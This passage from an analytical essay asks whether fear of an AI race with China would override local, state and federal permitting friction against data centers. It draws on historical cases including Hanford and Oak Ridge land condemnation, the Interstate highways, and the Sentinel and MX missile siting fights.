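Local officials face the same incentives because only local people elect them. Neighbors can vote out a commissioner who approves an unpopular campus for the good of the country. The incentive is weaker for Michigan's utility commissioners, whom the governor appoints, and for judges, who are supposed to apply the law regardless of local opinion.

When one veto holder gives way, the others can still block a project. For example, New Mexico's refusal still stood after a federal agency let Project Jupiter's pipeline cross federal land.

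Developers can change local officials' incentives more easily than presidents can. The $14 million promised at Saline comes to about $6,100 per resident, more than 200 times each resident's $29 share of victory in the example. If local officials do give in and approve a project, money is a more likely reason than patriotism, but a researcher who sees only the approval could easily mistake one for the other.

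The same incentives can work against the local veto. People in a distant city get some of the tax revenue from a data center and hear none of the noise, so their state legislators can have reason to overrule the neighbors who refuse it. West Virginia's legislature overruled its counties in this way. Local vetoes are safer when many districts expect a data center, or when voters across the state fear higher electricity bills, because more legislators then have constituents who share the harm.

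### Many vetoes and many sites

A simple calculation shows how much protection dispersed vetoes give. Suppose that five bodies must each approve a site, and that race pressure makes each of them 80% likely to agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If the national government wins one of them over completely, the chance rises only to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Race pressure could strongly affect every official involved and still leave most sites blocked.

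But a developer doesn't need most sites. If it applies in five places, and these also decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − (1 − 0.33)⁵ ≈ 0.86.

Dispersed power therefore gives opponents many chances to stop a particular project, but it also gives developers many places to try. The second calculation depends on the five places deciding independently, which Christiano assumed and Yudkowsky denied. If they always decide alike, applying to all five is no better than applying to one, and the chance stays at 33%. A national shift in opinion about data centers, or a single rule covering all five sites, would push the figure toward 33%.

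This model treats a refusal as final. In practice a developer can sue, redesign the project or offer more money, which turns some refusals into delays. So the 33% is better read as the chance of getting through without a serious obstacle.

### Whether rich developers can pay or move

*NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?*, a short thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about whether "not in my backyard" opposition, of the kind that blocks new housing, could be used to limit data centers. The forum is a discussion site whose users include many people concerned about AI risk. One commenter called the idea "rather silly" because AI companies would pay more, convert another large building, or go elsewhere. The commenter compared it to trying to make Elon Musk homeless, since restrictive zoning raises rents and pushes out the poorest first.

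The Musk comparison is about one buyer, but the pace of AI depends on total computing capacity. If a city stops building homes, Musk can still buy one, but the number of homes stops growing. Similarly, if a country stopped building data centers, AI companies would first outbid banks and online shops for the existing ones. Suppose the country has 10 gigawatts of data centers, AI uses 4 of them, and AI companies want to double their capacity every year. They could expand to all 10 gigawatts, 2.5 times what they had, in about 16 months. After that, they couldn't buy more capacity in that country at any price. So the objection is right for a while, and it is also right that the richest AI companies would be the last to suffer, which should discourage anyone who hopes to slow the most advanced models.

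Converting other buildings is harder than the reply suggests. An empty warehouse lacks the 1.4 gigawatts of power that the Saline campus needs, and requesting that much would involve the utility and probably state regulators.

The developers' best option is to move, since a data center does not have to be near its customers the way a home has to be near a job. The objection therefore depends on refusals staying scattered.

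### Friction as a help to the country that keeps it

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California who writes about Chinese regulation, argues in *Angela Huyue Zhang says public opposition may be the best defense* (2026) that local opposition can help the country that tolerates it. She is responding to technology executives who warn that such opposition will let China win the AI race. Her main evidence is what happened when China built with little resistance.

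In 2022 China accelerated a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which moves computing from the crowded east to western regions with cheap land and abundant energy. Many valuable uses of AI, such as chatbots and financial services, need fast responses, which distant data centers struggle to provide. Wind and solar power were intermittent, and the electricity was hard to send long distances, but local governments kept subsidizing new sites. Zhang reports estimates that some western data centers run at only 20–30% of capacity, and that China canceled more than 100 projects between the start of 2024 and mid-2025. Idle sites are expensive because AI chips soon become outdated.

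She concludes that local opposition disciplines developers by making them explain who will use a facility and what happens if demand falls short. It also slows the loss of jobs to AI, giving workers and institutions time to adapt.

The Chinese surplus may be due more to subsidies than to the absence of protest. An American company spending its own money already has reason to check that there will be customers, although tax breaks weaken that reason. Residents also tend to ask about local effects rather than demand. The Saline settlement dealt with farmland, fire services and noise, not with how much computing OpenAI would need. Delay would hold up projects with signed tenants too, but it might still achieve some of what Zhang wants, because projects without a tenant are less likely to survive a year of hearings than those with one.

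Zhang's argument could help legal friction last by giving officials a way to defend it without opposing the race. A governor could say that hearings keep the country from wasting money it needs to compete with China. Zhang also describes the power to challenge data centers as one of the few forms of leverage ordinary Americans have over AI companies. Residents who value that power as leverage may be harder to win over with concessions such as quieter fans or a new fire engine, which give them no influence over AI.

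But she concedes that restrictions could go too far and leave the United States without the computing capacity it needs to compete. An official who thought this had already happened could accept her whole argument and still vote to shorten the hearings.

### The case for a split between federal and local permits

An intermediate view is that legal friction disappears for federal permits, because a president can press federal agencies to hurry, but survives for other permits.

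If this is right, the durability of American permitting law varies by site. Suppose two sites each face 12 months of legal delay in ordinary times. One is on federal land, and federal reviews account for 9 of its months. The other is on private land and needs only state and local approvals, as Saline largely did. If race pressure removes all the federal delay and nothing else, the site on federal land keeps 3 months of delay, a durability of one quarter, and the private site keeps all 12. Developers would then have a reason to look for federal land, even though it subjects them to NEPA, because federal reviews are the ones Washington can speed up.

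The division is less clear in practice. Federal agencies do not all respond to a president in the same way. The Bureau of Land Management sped up Project Jupiter's pipeline, while FERC slowed it down. Federal judges can also halt a project that every federal agency supports. And Congress could make many state and local decisions federal by preempting them, so the intermediate view assumes that Congress will be unwilling or too divided to do so.

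### What the three views predict

| | Friction gives way | Friction survives | The permit holder decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal permits under strong race pressure | Delay mostly disappears | Delay shrinks, but statutes and lawsuits preserve much of it | Delay mostly disappears |
| State and local refusals | Higher governments override them, or the refusing bodies change their minds | They mostly stand | They mostly stand, except where a project can move to federal land |
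| Where developers build | Wherever power and equipment allow | Wherever local officials consent | Increasingly on federal land |
| What would count most against the view | Leaders who believe in a race accept a local veto over a site they badly want | Legislatures remove local vetoes across the country because of the race | Federal and local delays shrink by similar amounts |

We would expect faster federal permits whether legal friction gives way everywhere or only in Washington, so they don't help decide between these views. A county's refusal is weak evidence against Shulman if few people there believed a decisive race was under way, because his prediction is about what happens once the stakes are clear.

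The most informative cases are those in which national leaders feared a rival would get ahead, wanted a particular piece of land, and met an owner, a state or a local body that would not cooperate. If the leaders got the land anyway, it matters whether they used powers available in peacetime or needed a war.

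## Does it take a war? Land for the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is close to the most informative kind of case, since its leaders feared a rival and wanted land whose residents did not want to leave. In *Manhattan*, the Army historian Vincent Jones (1985) describes the United States in early 1943 as engaged in "what was believed to be a desperate race with Germany." But the country was also at war, and the effects of the race are hard to separate from those of the war.

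The Army made plutonium at Hanford, in the dry south of Washington State, where it could draw water from the Columbia River and electricity from two federal dams. It enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hanford was by far the larger site, at about 428,000 acres, or 670 square miles. The Manhattan District, the Army office that ran the project, counted nearly 2,000 owners and about 1,500 residents in its own history of the purchase. Schroeder's *Displacement at Hanford* puts the number displaced at about 2,000. Most of the land was sagebrush so poor that 120 acres could support only five sheep, but the site also included three small towns surrounded by irrigated orchards and vineyards. The Army planned to buy the core outright and lease a ring around it. Owners on the outer approaches could stay if they promised not to let the population there grow.

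### Possession first, price later

The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the Secretary of War buy or condemn any real estate he considered necessary for war purposes. Condemnation is the court process through which a government takes land and pays for it. On February 23, 1943, the government asked a federal court for 193,833 acres at Hanford, and Judge Lewis Schwellenbach granted possession as of the same day. The Army had barely begun to value the farms and had not paid any of the owners. According to the Office of the Chief of Engineers' *Basic Data on Hanford Engineer Works* (1943), the Army went to court even against owners who might have sold willingly because condemnation was the fastest way to get the whole area.

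An order of possession lets the government use land that it does not yet own. To become the owner, the Army filed declarations of taking. Manhattan District (1947), the companion history of the Oak Ridge purchase, explains how these worked:

1. Army staff appraised a tract, found out who owned it, and prepared a map and a legal description.
2. The Secretary of War signed a declaration that named the laws authorizing the purchase, the planned use, the interest the government wanted (such as full ownership or a lease), and its estimate of a fair price.
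3. The Justice Department filed the declaration in federal court with a check for the estimated price. The government then owned the land.
4. The owner could withdraw part of the money, usually 75% at Oak Ridge, and still demand more. An owner whose title was unclear might get less.
5. The two sides negotiated. If they failed to agree, a jury set the price, and the government paid any shortfall with interest.

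An owner could dispute the price for years, but the dispute did not stop anyone from building on the land.

The government could use this procedure without a war. A Supreme Court case summarized by law.co concerned a declaration of taking for a project the government had committed to in August 1937. Some families at Oak Ridge had moved there only recently, after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal dam-building agency, forced them off their previous land.

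| | Oak Ridge | Hanford |
|---|---|---|
| Land in the first court petition | 56,200 acres | 193,833 acres |
| Army gets possession | October 7, 1942 | February 23, 1943 |
| First declaration of taking | Mid-November 1942 | May 20, 1943 |
| First jury trial over price | May 18, 1943 | October 7, 1943 |

The war powers let the Army start building before it had any declarations ready. According to Manhattan District (1946), a volume on construction, work at Hanford began on March 18, 1943. That was 63 days before the first declaration. In peacetime, the builders would probably have had to wait until the government filed declarations for the construction area. The wait could have been fairly short, since the first declarations at Oak Ridge came about six weeks after the petition. Judging by these dates, the war powers saved weeks or perhaps a few months.

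The ordinary power to take land first and settle the price later probably saved much more time. At the end of 1946, 21 months after the builders had finished, 237 of the Hanford land cases were still open. If the Army had needed to agree on every price before starting construction, it might not have built the reactors before the war ended.

### How much notice people got

On March 6, 1943, the government told Hanford's residents that they would have to leave. Accounts differ on how long residents had. Schroeder reports that most notices gave 30 days. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Civilian Displacement* (2017) gives 28 to 90 days, while Loeb (1982), a journalist who wrote a book about Hanford, gives 15 to 30.

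The disagreement probably arises partly because the Army cleared the site in stages. It emptied the construction area first and let other farmers stay to harvest their crops. In May, it still planned to let most of them remain until November. But it had trouble controlling who was picking the fruit, and theft was spreading. On July 5, it ordered everyone still living on the land it was buying to leave, and the Manhattan District's history records that they got two days' notice. So some residents got much less notice than any of the three ranges suggests.

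At Oak Ridge, the first families had to leave by November 15, 1942, less than six weeks after the court order, and others had until as late as February 1943. The judge let owners keep using land the project did not yet need, and reserved the power to settle disputes about what the project needed. The Army gave some families extra time and never asked the court to evict anyone.

Native Americans got less from this process than the farmers did. The Wanapum lived year-round along the Columbia at Hanford, and the Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce also used the area. According to the museum, the government excluded them all and paid them nothing. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge, promised to truck the Wanapum to their fishing grounds. Schroeder reports that the military gave them permission to fish near the town of White Bluffs in 1943 and withdrew it two years later.

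### When the landowner is a state

Washington State and its counties owned about a fifth of the land at Hanford. They could not keep the Army off it in 1943 because the federal government could condemn the land without their consent, which left them in much the same position as the farmers. By contrast, New Mexico's State Land Office could keep Project Jupiter's gas pipeline off state land in 2026.

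Washington State could still argue about compensation, and did so for more than a decade. In July 1943, the federal government began a case to take the highways that crossed the site. The case was still on appeal in 1954, when the reactors had been running for about ten years. The main question in the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. United States* (1954) was whether a jury had enough evidence to find that the state needed a replacement road.

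### Most owners waited for their money

A year after the Army took possession, most of the owners whose land it had taken through the court had received nothing. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, gave the figures in a March 1944 memorandum, *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington*. The site had about 2,000 tracts. The Army had bought 683 of them directly and paid the owners. It had taken about 1,200 more through the court and had paid for 226 of those in part and 110 in full, which left more than 850 for which it had paid nothing.

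The deposits were supposed to prevent this. But the judge would not release any money without a completely clear title, and the first partial payments came only in July 1943, when the Army was already expelling the last residents. Many farmers therefore had to find new homes before they had the money to buy them, while land prices were rising.

The total cost of the land was close to the first estimate. The Office of the Chief of Engineers expected to spend about $5,153,700. By the end of 1946, the Manhattan District had recorded about $5.15 million in land costs, including money set aside for unsettled cases but excluding administration and about $20,000 a year for leases. The match is partly a coincidence, because juries pushed up the price of many tracts but the Army bought only about 127,000 acres outright, rather than the planned 193,833 (a figure that probably included some land the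 government already owned).

Even a much larger land bill would not have mattered to the project. The museum's figures imply that the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, so the land at Hanford accounted for roughly a quarter of 1% of the total. Matthias preferred to settle out of court when he could, even at a higher price, because the project could spare money more easily than time.

### The fight over prices

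The owners organized quickly. The Army bought its first tract on March 10, 1943. The next day, a lawyer for the local irrigation districts, the public bodies that supplied farms with water, came to the project office to discuss compensation. His law firm later represented many of the farmers.

The Army's decision to let people stay for the harvest made the dispute worse. Its appraisers had valued the farms as of February, when nothing was growing. The season was exceptionally good and crop prices rose, so the Justice Department asked for new valuations that included the crops. Owners who had not yet sold had good reason to hold out. After the July expulsion, the Army brought in federal prisoners to pick the fruit, which angered the former owners further.

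Then juries began to award far more than the government had offered. Before the first trial in October 1943, the Army settled about 108 tracts a month. In the six months after the trial, it settled fewer than seven a month. In some later trials, the jury awarded more than the owner's witnesses had said the land was worth. Schroeder writes that courts often doubled the compensation. The Army had similar trouble at Oak Ridge, where jury verdicts on 149 tracts came to 41% more than the first appraisals. Members of a House subcommittee went to Tennessee in August 1943 to hear complaints of coercion and underpayment.

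Government officials also disagreed about the appraisals. Norman Littell, the assistant attorney general in charge of the government's land cases, told the court in October 1944 that the Army's appraisals contained basic errors. He asked the judge not to schedule more trials while his staff reviewed 771 remaining tracts. Littell lost his post seven weeks later. The Manhattan District insisted in its history that its appraisers had done nothing wrong, but it was defending its own work, and the jury awards give some support to Littell's criticism.

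Some of the cases outlasted the war by a decade. *United States v. Priest Rapids Irr. Dist* (Bone, 1949) held that the government owed one irrigation district a further $302,856 for its power plant and other property. That sum was about 6% of the original estimate for the whole site. The chief judge dissented, arguing that the district would still not receive the payment the Constitution guarantees. In 1955, Judge Orr of the same court was still considering appeals involving the other district, at Richland.

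### Why none of this slowed the builders

None of these disputes appears to have delayed construction. Work was under way about seven months before the first jury heard a case, and it finished on March 31, 1945, with hundreds of prices still unsettled. The Manhattan District concluded that it had obtained the land within the time the project required. The District was judging its own performance, but the dates support its conclusion.

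The disputes were not on the critical path because almost everyone was fighting over money. Loeb reports that a few farmers briefly defended their land with shotguns, but the lawyers contested prices, and winning a higher price could not halt the work.

Groves wanted the trials finished quickly to protect secrecy. Juries sometimes visited a farm before deciding what it was worth, and he did not want them on the site. He urged the Justice Department to assign more staff and seek more judges, and asked it to arrange for juries to decide without seeing the land.

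### A race that the residents knew nothing about

Secrecy also limits what we can learn from Hanford about race pressure. A small group of leaders believed that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, but the people who lost their farms knew only that there was a war and that the Army wanted their land. According to Schroeder, their guesses about what it was for ranged from a poison gas factory to a toilet paper plant. The jurors had no better information, and Judge Schwellenbach probably didn't either.

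The Manhattan Project shows what leaders will do when they believe they are in a race, but not whether that belief can persuade a judge, a state official or a neighbor. If the war made residents and officials more willing to cooperate, a race without a war might not have the same effect. Nobody would tell residents what the project was, so they could not object to the project itself, as thousands of people did in their comments on Project Jupiter.

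Keeping the purpose secret hurt the Army too. Residents saw the name of DuPont, the chemical company building the plant, on workers' badges. A false rumor spread that the government was taking their farms for a private business, when DuPont was in fact working as a government contractor. The Manhattan District believed that the rumor had turned potential jurors against the government. If the government took land today for a data center that a company would own and operate, the same complaint would be accurate, and opponents would know it from the start.

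### Most of today's permits did not exist

In 1943, the government could approve plutonium production without studying its effects on the Columbia River. Congress did not pass NEPA until 27 years after the Army took possession of Hanford, and the federal wetlands and air permits that a data center may need today also came later. Schroeder notes that catastrophic quantities of pollutants accumulated at the site. An environmental review might have reduced the damage or delayed the reactors, but the government never had to choose between limiting pollution and building quickly.

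Hanford is therefore evidence about property rights, which the government overrode. There was no environmental review to suspend, so the case is a poor guide to whether modern permitting law would hold. AI developers can also often get around landowners who refuse to sell by finding one who will, as at Saline Township.

### Before the war

The closest test of race pressure without war is the 26 months between October 1939 and December 1941, when the United States was at peace but its leaders had reason to fear a race. President Roosevelt approved uranium research at the start of that period because he thought the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). But the work was still research, and the president's science advisers did not recommend acquiring production sites until June 1942. No landowner stood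 in the way before the United States entered the war, so we don't know whether fear of a race alone would have been enough for the government to remove one.

The evidence about Congress is better. In July 1940, 17 months before the country was at war, Congress passed an act to speed up national defense that authorized the Secretary of War to build and operate military plants. The Army later listed this act among its legal authorities for Oak Ridge. Congress was therefore willing to grant large building powers because it feared a war the country had not yet joined. But Germany had just defeated France, and a rival's lead in AI may never look as threatening to legislators.

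Leaders would still need a statute to take land, however strongly they believed they were in a race. Even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without a statute. With authority and money from Congress, a peacetime government could probably have taken Hanford by filing declarations of taking, as it did for other projects. It would have started somewhat later and had more trouble hiding what it was building.

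## Does a defense rationale work in peacetime? The Interstate highways and Cold War missile sites

The government built Hanford during a war as well as a race, and the effects of the two are easier to separate in the Cold War. For four decades American leaders feared that the Soviet Union might gain a decisive military lead, while most domestic construction took place under peacetime law. The wars in Korea and Vietnam never mobilized the country to the extent it had been in 1943. Federal officials cited the Soviet or Chinese threat to justify a national road network, missile defenses near large cities and a huge missile base in the western desert.

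### Federal money and state builders

The Interstate highways are a national network of fast roads that drivers can enter only at interchanges. Congress authorized the network in 1944 but gave it no dedicated money until 1952, and then only a token amount. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 provided about $25 billion over 13 years. Richard Weingroff, who wrote many of the Federal Highway Administration's histories of the program, describes the financing in *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956*. Congress raised the fuel tax from two to three cents a gallon and put the revenue in a new Highway Trust Fund. If the fund ran short, the government had to cut its payments to the states.

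The federal government paid 90% of the cost of the Interstates, and more in western states with a lot of public land. The states paid the rest, chose the exact routes, built the roads and still own them.

States normally took land under their own laws. The final text of the act, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal-Aid Highway and Highway Revenue Acts of 1956* (1956), offered them a faster way. A state that could not get land, or could not get it promptly, could ask the Secretary of Commerce to take it under the 1931 law on declarations of taking, the procedure the Army had used at Hanford. But the Secretary could take private land only if the state asked, so the federal government could not use this power to override a reluctant governor. The act also directed federal agencies to cooperate when a road had to cross public land.

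A state planning a road through or around a town had to certify that it had held a public hearing, or offered to, and that it had considered the economic effects of the road's location. It sent the hearing transcript to Washington with its plans. Nobody at the hearing could veto the road, and the act did not require the state to consider noise, parks or pollution.

### How much the defense purpose counted

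Congress renamed the network the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways "because of its primary importance to the national defense." Earlier votes suggest that other things mattered more to Congress. Representative George Fallon's 1955 bill already included "Defense" in the name, and the House defeated it 292 to 123. Both chambers also rejected President Eisenhower's plan that year.

They did this in 1955. Early that year, China seemed ready to attack the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan over two small islands. The Federal Highway Administration's *Civil Defense, 1955* quotes a biographer of Eisenhower who thought the United States came closer to using atomic weapons then than at any other time in Eisenhower's presidency.

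The 1955 bills failed because of disagreements over how to pay for the highways. Harry Byrd, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, opposed Eisenhower's plan to borrow, while trucking, oil and tire companies lobbied against Fallon's taxes. In 1956 the president gave up on borrowing, and the truckers accepted a tax increase that they considered fairer. Every member of Congress had also received a book of maps showing where the new roads would run in 100 urban areas. The Soviet threat had changed little in the nine months since the House rejected the old bill, but the House passed the new one, with its revised tax, by 388 to 19. The Senate approved the final version by 89 to 1.

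Supporters' main defense argument was that people would need the roads to flee the cities before a nuclear attack. Eisenhower's advisory committee said at least 70 million people would have to leave. Senator Pat McNamara of Detroit replied that he would rather escape through the alleys, because a single crash could block a freeway. The mayor of Kansas City, when senators asked him about evacuation, said his city needed the roads every day. Weingroff's *Original Intent* notes that Eisenhower also wanted to speed up or slow down road building to smooth out unemployment, which one of his economic advisers called the plan's "fundamental purpose."

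In July 1956 highway officials agreed that bridges over the Interstates needed 14 feet of clearance, which the Pentagon had earlier called adequate for most military vehicles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Pentagon asked for 17 feet so that trucks could carry large missiles. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*, the two sides agreed in 1960 on 16 feet for rural roads and for a single route through each urban area. In 1969 the most important military routes still had 350 structures that were too low. The same page states that civilian benefits were the network's primary justification, and that military needs alone could not have justified the expense.

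The defense rationale may have helped justify raising the federal share of the cost from 60% under the previous act to 90%, but the governors' refusal to raise state taxes seems to have been a more direct cause. The 1956 act is thus weak evidence that fear of a rival can win money and land for a project with little civilian appeal, and better evidence that a popular project can be labeled a defense project.

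### Opponents acquire legal powers

The mayors who supported the program in 1955 mostly wanted relief from traffic. They did not raise the objections that would dominate the debate once construction reached their cities, such as the loss of homes, parks and historic districts. An official of the American Municipal Association, which represented 12,000 municipalities, wrote in 1956 that cities would want the routes to run through their slums rather than their better districts. The routes often did run through slums, and the National Archives' *National Interstate and Defense Highways Act (1956)* records that the roads destroyed housing, much of it in poorer sections. Residents could speak at a hearing, but the state could still take their homes afterward.

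In January 1959, 15 months after Sputnik, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors went further and voted against most of the freeways that California planned to build in the city. The vote mattered because ordinary state law required a city's agreement before the state could close city streets for a freeway, so the opponents did not need an environmental statute. The Embarcadero Freeway, on the waterfront, was supposed to reach the Golden Gate Bridge but never did.

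General J. S. Bragdon, Eisenhower's assistant for public works planning, also had doubts about the urban highways. He recommended fewer urban miles and a moratorium on all urban projects until cities had proper plans, according to Mertz's *The Bragdon Committee*. The moratorium would have halted the part of the system meant for evacuating cities, even though Eisenhower had argued for the roads as a defense measure.

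In 1966 Congress gave highway opponents a federal rule to enforce. Under Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act, the Secretary of Transportation could approve a road through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. The rule made no exception for the Interstates, even though the system's official name included the word "defense." In 1970 NEPA added a requirement for environmental studies.

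The Supreme Court decided how strictly to read Section 4(f) in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Interstate 40 was to cross a large wooded park in Memphis, and residents sued the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe. The government argued that he could balance the park against the cost of other routes and the disruption they would cause. The Court reasoned that a park would nearly always lose on that test, because parkland is cheap for the government to use and nobody lives there, so Congress must have meant to give parks more protection. The Court also told judges to examine the record the Secretary had when he decided, rather than explanations his lawyers wrote afterward. Volpe later declined to approve the route, and the highway never went through the park.

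The case made it easier for citizens to challenge federal agencies on other subjects. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, count at least 11 major federal laws from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s that made the government consider citizens' concerns. Congress passed them while the United States and the Soviet Union were adding nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

### What the planners got

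| | Plan in 1956 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Miles built with Interstate construction funds | 41,000 | 42,795 |
| Construction time | 13 years | More than 40 years |
| Federal cost in 2016 dollars | $192 billion | More than $504 billion |

The network grew because Congress added miles, but opponents stopped several important sections. Besides the road through Overton Park, these included parts of Interstate 95, the main route along the East Coast. Local opposition stopped the sections planned through the middle of Boston and Washington, and through traffic now uses the ring roads. The defense purpose did not secure a freeway through Washington, even though Eisenhower had especially worried about evacuating the city. New Jersey abandoned another part of I-95, the Somerset Freeway, which left a gap north of Philadelphia until a new connection opened in 2018, 62 years after the act.

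Friction explains only part of the delay. The 1956 estimate left out many urban roads, and the trust fund had its first financial crisis soon after Congress increased spending in 1958. Most of the system opened fairly quickly. Brooks and Liscow report that the states built 54% of the miles in the 1960s and 31% in the 1970s. At most 69% was therefore open by the end of 1969, even if all the remaining 15% was built in the 1950s. Congress had expected the whole system to be complete by roughly then. Weingroff observes in *Designating the Urban Interstates* that the urban sections were the hardest to build, partly because of the engineering and partly because of their effects on people's homes and businesses.

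### Why a mile came to cost three times as much

Friction can also raise costs, and Brooks and Liscow tried to measure how much. They digitized data on each state's spending on new Interstates from 1956 on and matched it to the dates when individual miles opened. They left out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, D.C. States pay for a road before it opens, so Brooks and Liscow assigned part of each year's spending to miles that opened one or two years later. They grouped the years from 1958 to 1993 into six-year periods and adjusted for inflation.

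In 2016 dollars, a mile of Interstate cost about $8.5 million in the first period and about $16 million more by the mid-1980s. The rise became clear only from 1970.

States might simply have left the hardest miles until last. But the increase hardly changed when Brooks and Liscow adjusted for slope, water, population density and differences between states. For other causes, they asked how much costs would have risen if a factor had changed as it did while keeping its old relationship with cost:

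explained increase = (effect of the factor on cost before 1970) × (change in the factor after 1970).

| Factor | Share of the increase it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Geography and differences between states | None |
| Construction pay, on three measures | About 6%, not statistically significant |
| Family income | 31% |
| Home values | 51% |
| Income and home values together | 53% |
| Lawsuits over land use | 38% |
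| Lawsuits, income and home values together | 65% |

Materials prices were also fairly flat. Land and early engineering never made up more than 28% of a year's spending, and their share fell. So a mile became more expensive mainly because builders included more in it. Noise walls were almost unknown before the early 1970s and then spread steadily. The share of miles with elevated road rose by 28%, and routes became more winding.

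Brooks and Liscow suggest that one reason was "citizen voice", meaning the new laws, court decisions and citizens' groups that let people take their concerns directly to the government. Their best example is Interstate 696 in the suburbs of Detroit. The state built one section in the 1960s with little resistance. The other would have split a largely Jewish community, whose activists fought it for decades, partly in court. Michigan finally built that section in the 1980s at triple the cost. It hired a rabbi as a consultant, sank the road below ground level, covered parts of it with three 700-foot-long plazas, and added noise walls and footpaths.

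The statistical support is weaker. The measure of lawsuits counts each state's court cases that contain the phrase "land use," most of which presumably had nothing to do with highways. Lawsuits alone account for 38% of the increase, though the paper's introduction gives about a quarter. Adding them to income and home values raises the explained share only from 53% to 65%. Many other things changed around 1970, so a factor could look like a cause merely because it rose at the right time.

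A second test is more favorable to the idea that the new laws gave wealthier residents ways to get what they wanted. Before 1970, states where the new roads ran through richer areas did not spend significantly more per mile. Afterward they did, and the relationship grew stronger through the 1970s. But this is hard to reconcile with the table, which uses the pre-1970 relationship between income and cost to attribute 31% of the increase to income. Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that the two methods disagree, and they call their discussion of citizen voice speculative. Citizen voice probably raised costs, but the size of the effect is not yet known.

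The federal funding was supposed to get the roads built quickly, but it may also have made concessions easier for governors. Washington paid 90% of the cost, so a state that added $10 million of walls and plazas to satisfy the neighbors paid only $1 million itself.

Costs later rose further. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe found in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?* that the price of new Interstate lanes more than doubled between 1984 and 2008.

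### Sentinel and the suburbs

Unlike the Interstates, which had no single rival to beat by a certain date, the Sentinel missile defense system had a named opponent. The Johnson administration announced it in 1967 as a defense mainly against the long-range missiles that China might have in the 1970s. The plan called for 22 large radars and 672 interceptors, according to Army historian Lang (2015) in *SMDC History*. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the Army wanted to put some of them in the suburbs.

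Late in 1968 the Army drilled test holes at five places around Chicago, one of them in the village of Westchester. *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969) reported that a physicist at the nearby Argonne National Laboratory noticed and told the press. Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois told a U.S. House hearing in January 1969 that protest had followed the Army's announcements in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. The first sites were to be near Boston, where opponents spoke out at an Army meeting on January 29. Senator Edward Kennedy then wrote to the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, according to the history site nuclearabms.info. In February Laird stopped all land purchases and construction. On March 14 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system whose sites would be away from major cities.

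Legal obstacles played almost no part in this. NEPA did not exist yet, local zoning could not bind the Army, and the government could condemn any land whose owner refused to sell. The neighbors had no veto, but they had representatives in Congress, which had to approve funding for the system every year.

Nixon gave a strategic explanation for the change, saying that no system could really protect the cities and that the improving Soviet missile force made it more important to protect American missiles. The first two Safeguard sites were accordingly at missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. But the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes Safeguard's missions as essentially the same as Sentinel's, and Sentinel's designers had also expected it to help defend missile silos. If the missions were that similar, strategy explains why missile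 fields were a sensible choice, but the protests more likely explain why the suburban sites were dropped so quickly.

Party politics also favored moving the sites. Sentinel was a Democratic administration's program, so Nixon could change it without admitting a mistake. Time's *The ABM* noted in 1969 that Kennedy, who had become a leader of the opposition, might run against him in 1972. Cost seems less important to the choice of sites, because it was a reason to cancel the system rather than move it. The system was expected to cost about $5 billion, not counting research or operation, and the Vietnam War was already consuming the military budget.

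The move satisfied suburban residents but not the scientists and senators who thought missile defense would not work or would speed up the arms race. Several hundred people came to hear critics of Safeguard even in Fargo, North Dakota. In August 1969 the program survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. The Army completed one site, near Grand Forks, in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

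### MX in the desert

The MX was a large nuclear missile with ten warheads. American planners feared that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy missiles in fixed silos, whose positions the Soviet Union knew. In September 1979 President Carter decided to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah and move them from time to time. To be sure of destroying all 200, the Soviet Union would have had to aim at least 4,600 warheads at the shelters.

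Time's *Mormon leaders protest* compared the area to New Jersey and said the plan called for 9,000 miles of road and would cost $56 billion. Deseret News' *How the MX missile fits into the U.S. defense strategy* (1980) gave 12,000 miles of road, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Mormon opposition raises more doubt on MX siting* put the cost at $34 billion.

Local politicians at first supported the MX project, which promised jobs, but ranchers and environmental groups opposed it, according to EBSCO's *Activists Oppose Deployment of the MX Missile*. Some opponents worried about water and wildlife, and others about the morality of nuclear weapons. Still others understood that the shelters would turn a region of little interest to Soviet planners into their main target.

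NEPA applied this time, so the Air Force had to publish what the project would do to the desert. Such a study cannot forbid anything, but it gave opponents evidence from the Air Force itself. One opponent told the broadcaster WGBH that the impact statement had made it obvious that some forms of life would disappear from the area. No judge stopped the project. The law mainly contributed information, and probably time, since the review was still under way when Carter left office.

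On May 5, 1981, the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which about 70% of Utahns belonged, publicly opposed the plan. Their statement repeated earlier warnings about "the terrifying arms race," according to Mormonr's copy of the text. Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, a church member who already opposed the plan, told Time that the president would find the statement hard to ignore. On October 2, President Reagan announced a different plan.

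Sources disagree about how much the church mattered. *What was the MX Missile System?*, published by FAIR, a group that defends the church, describes support for the project as very high until the statement, which is hard to reconcile with the organized opposition that already existed. The Reno News & Review (2005) was more skeptical, observing that the church often waits until an issue is effectively settled before taking a position. The timing of the statement is consistent with both accounts.

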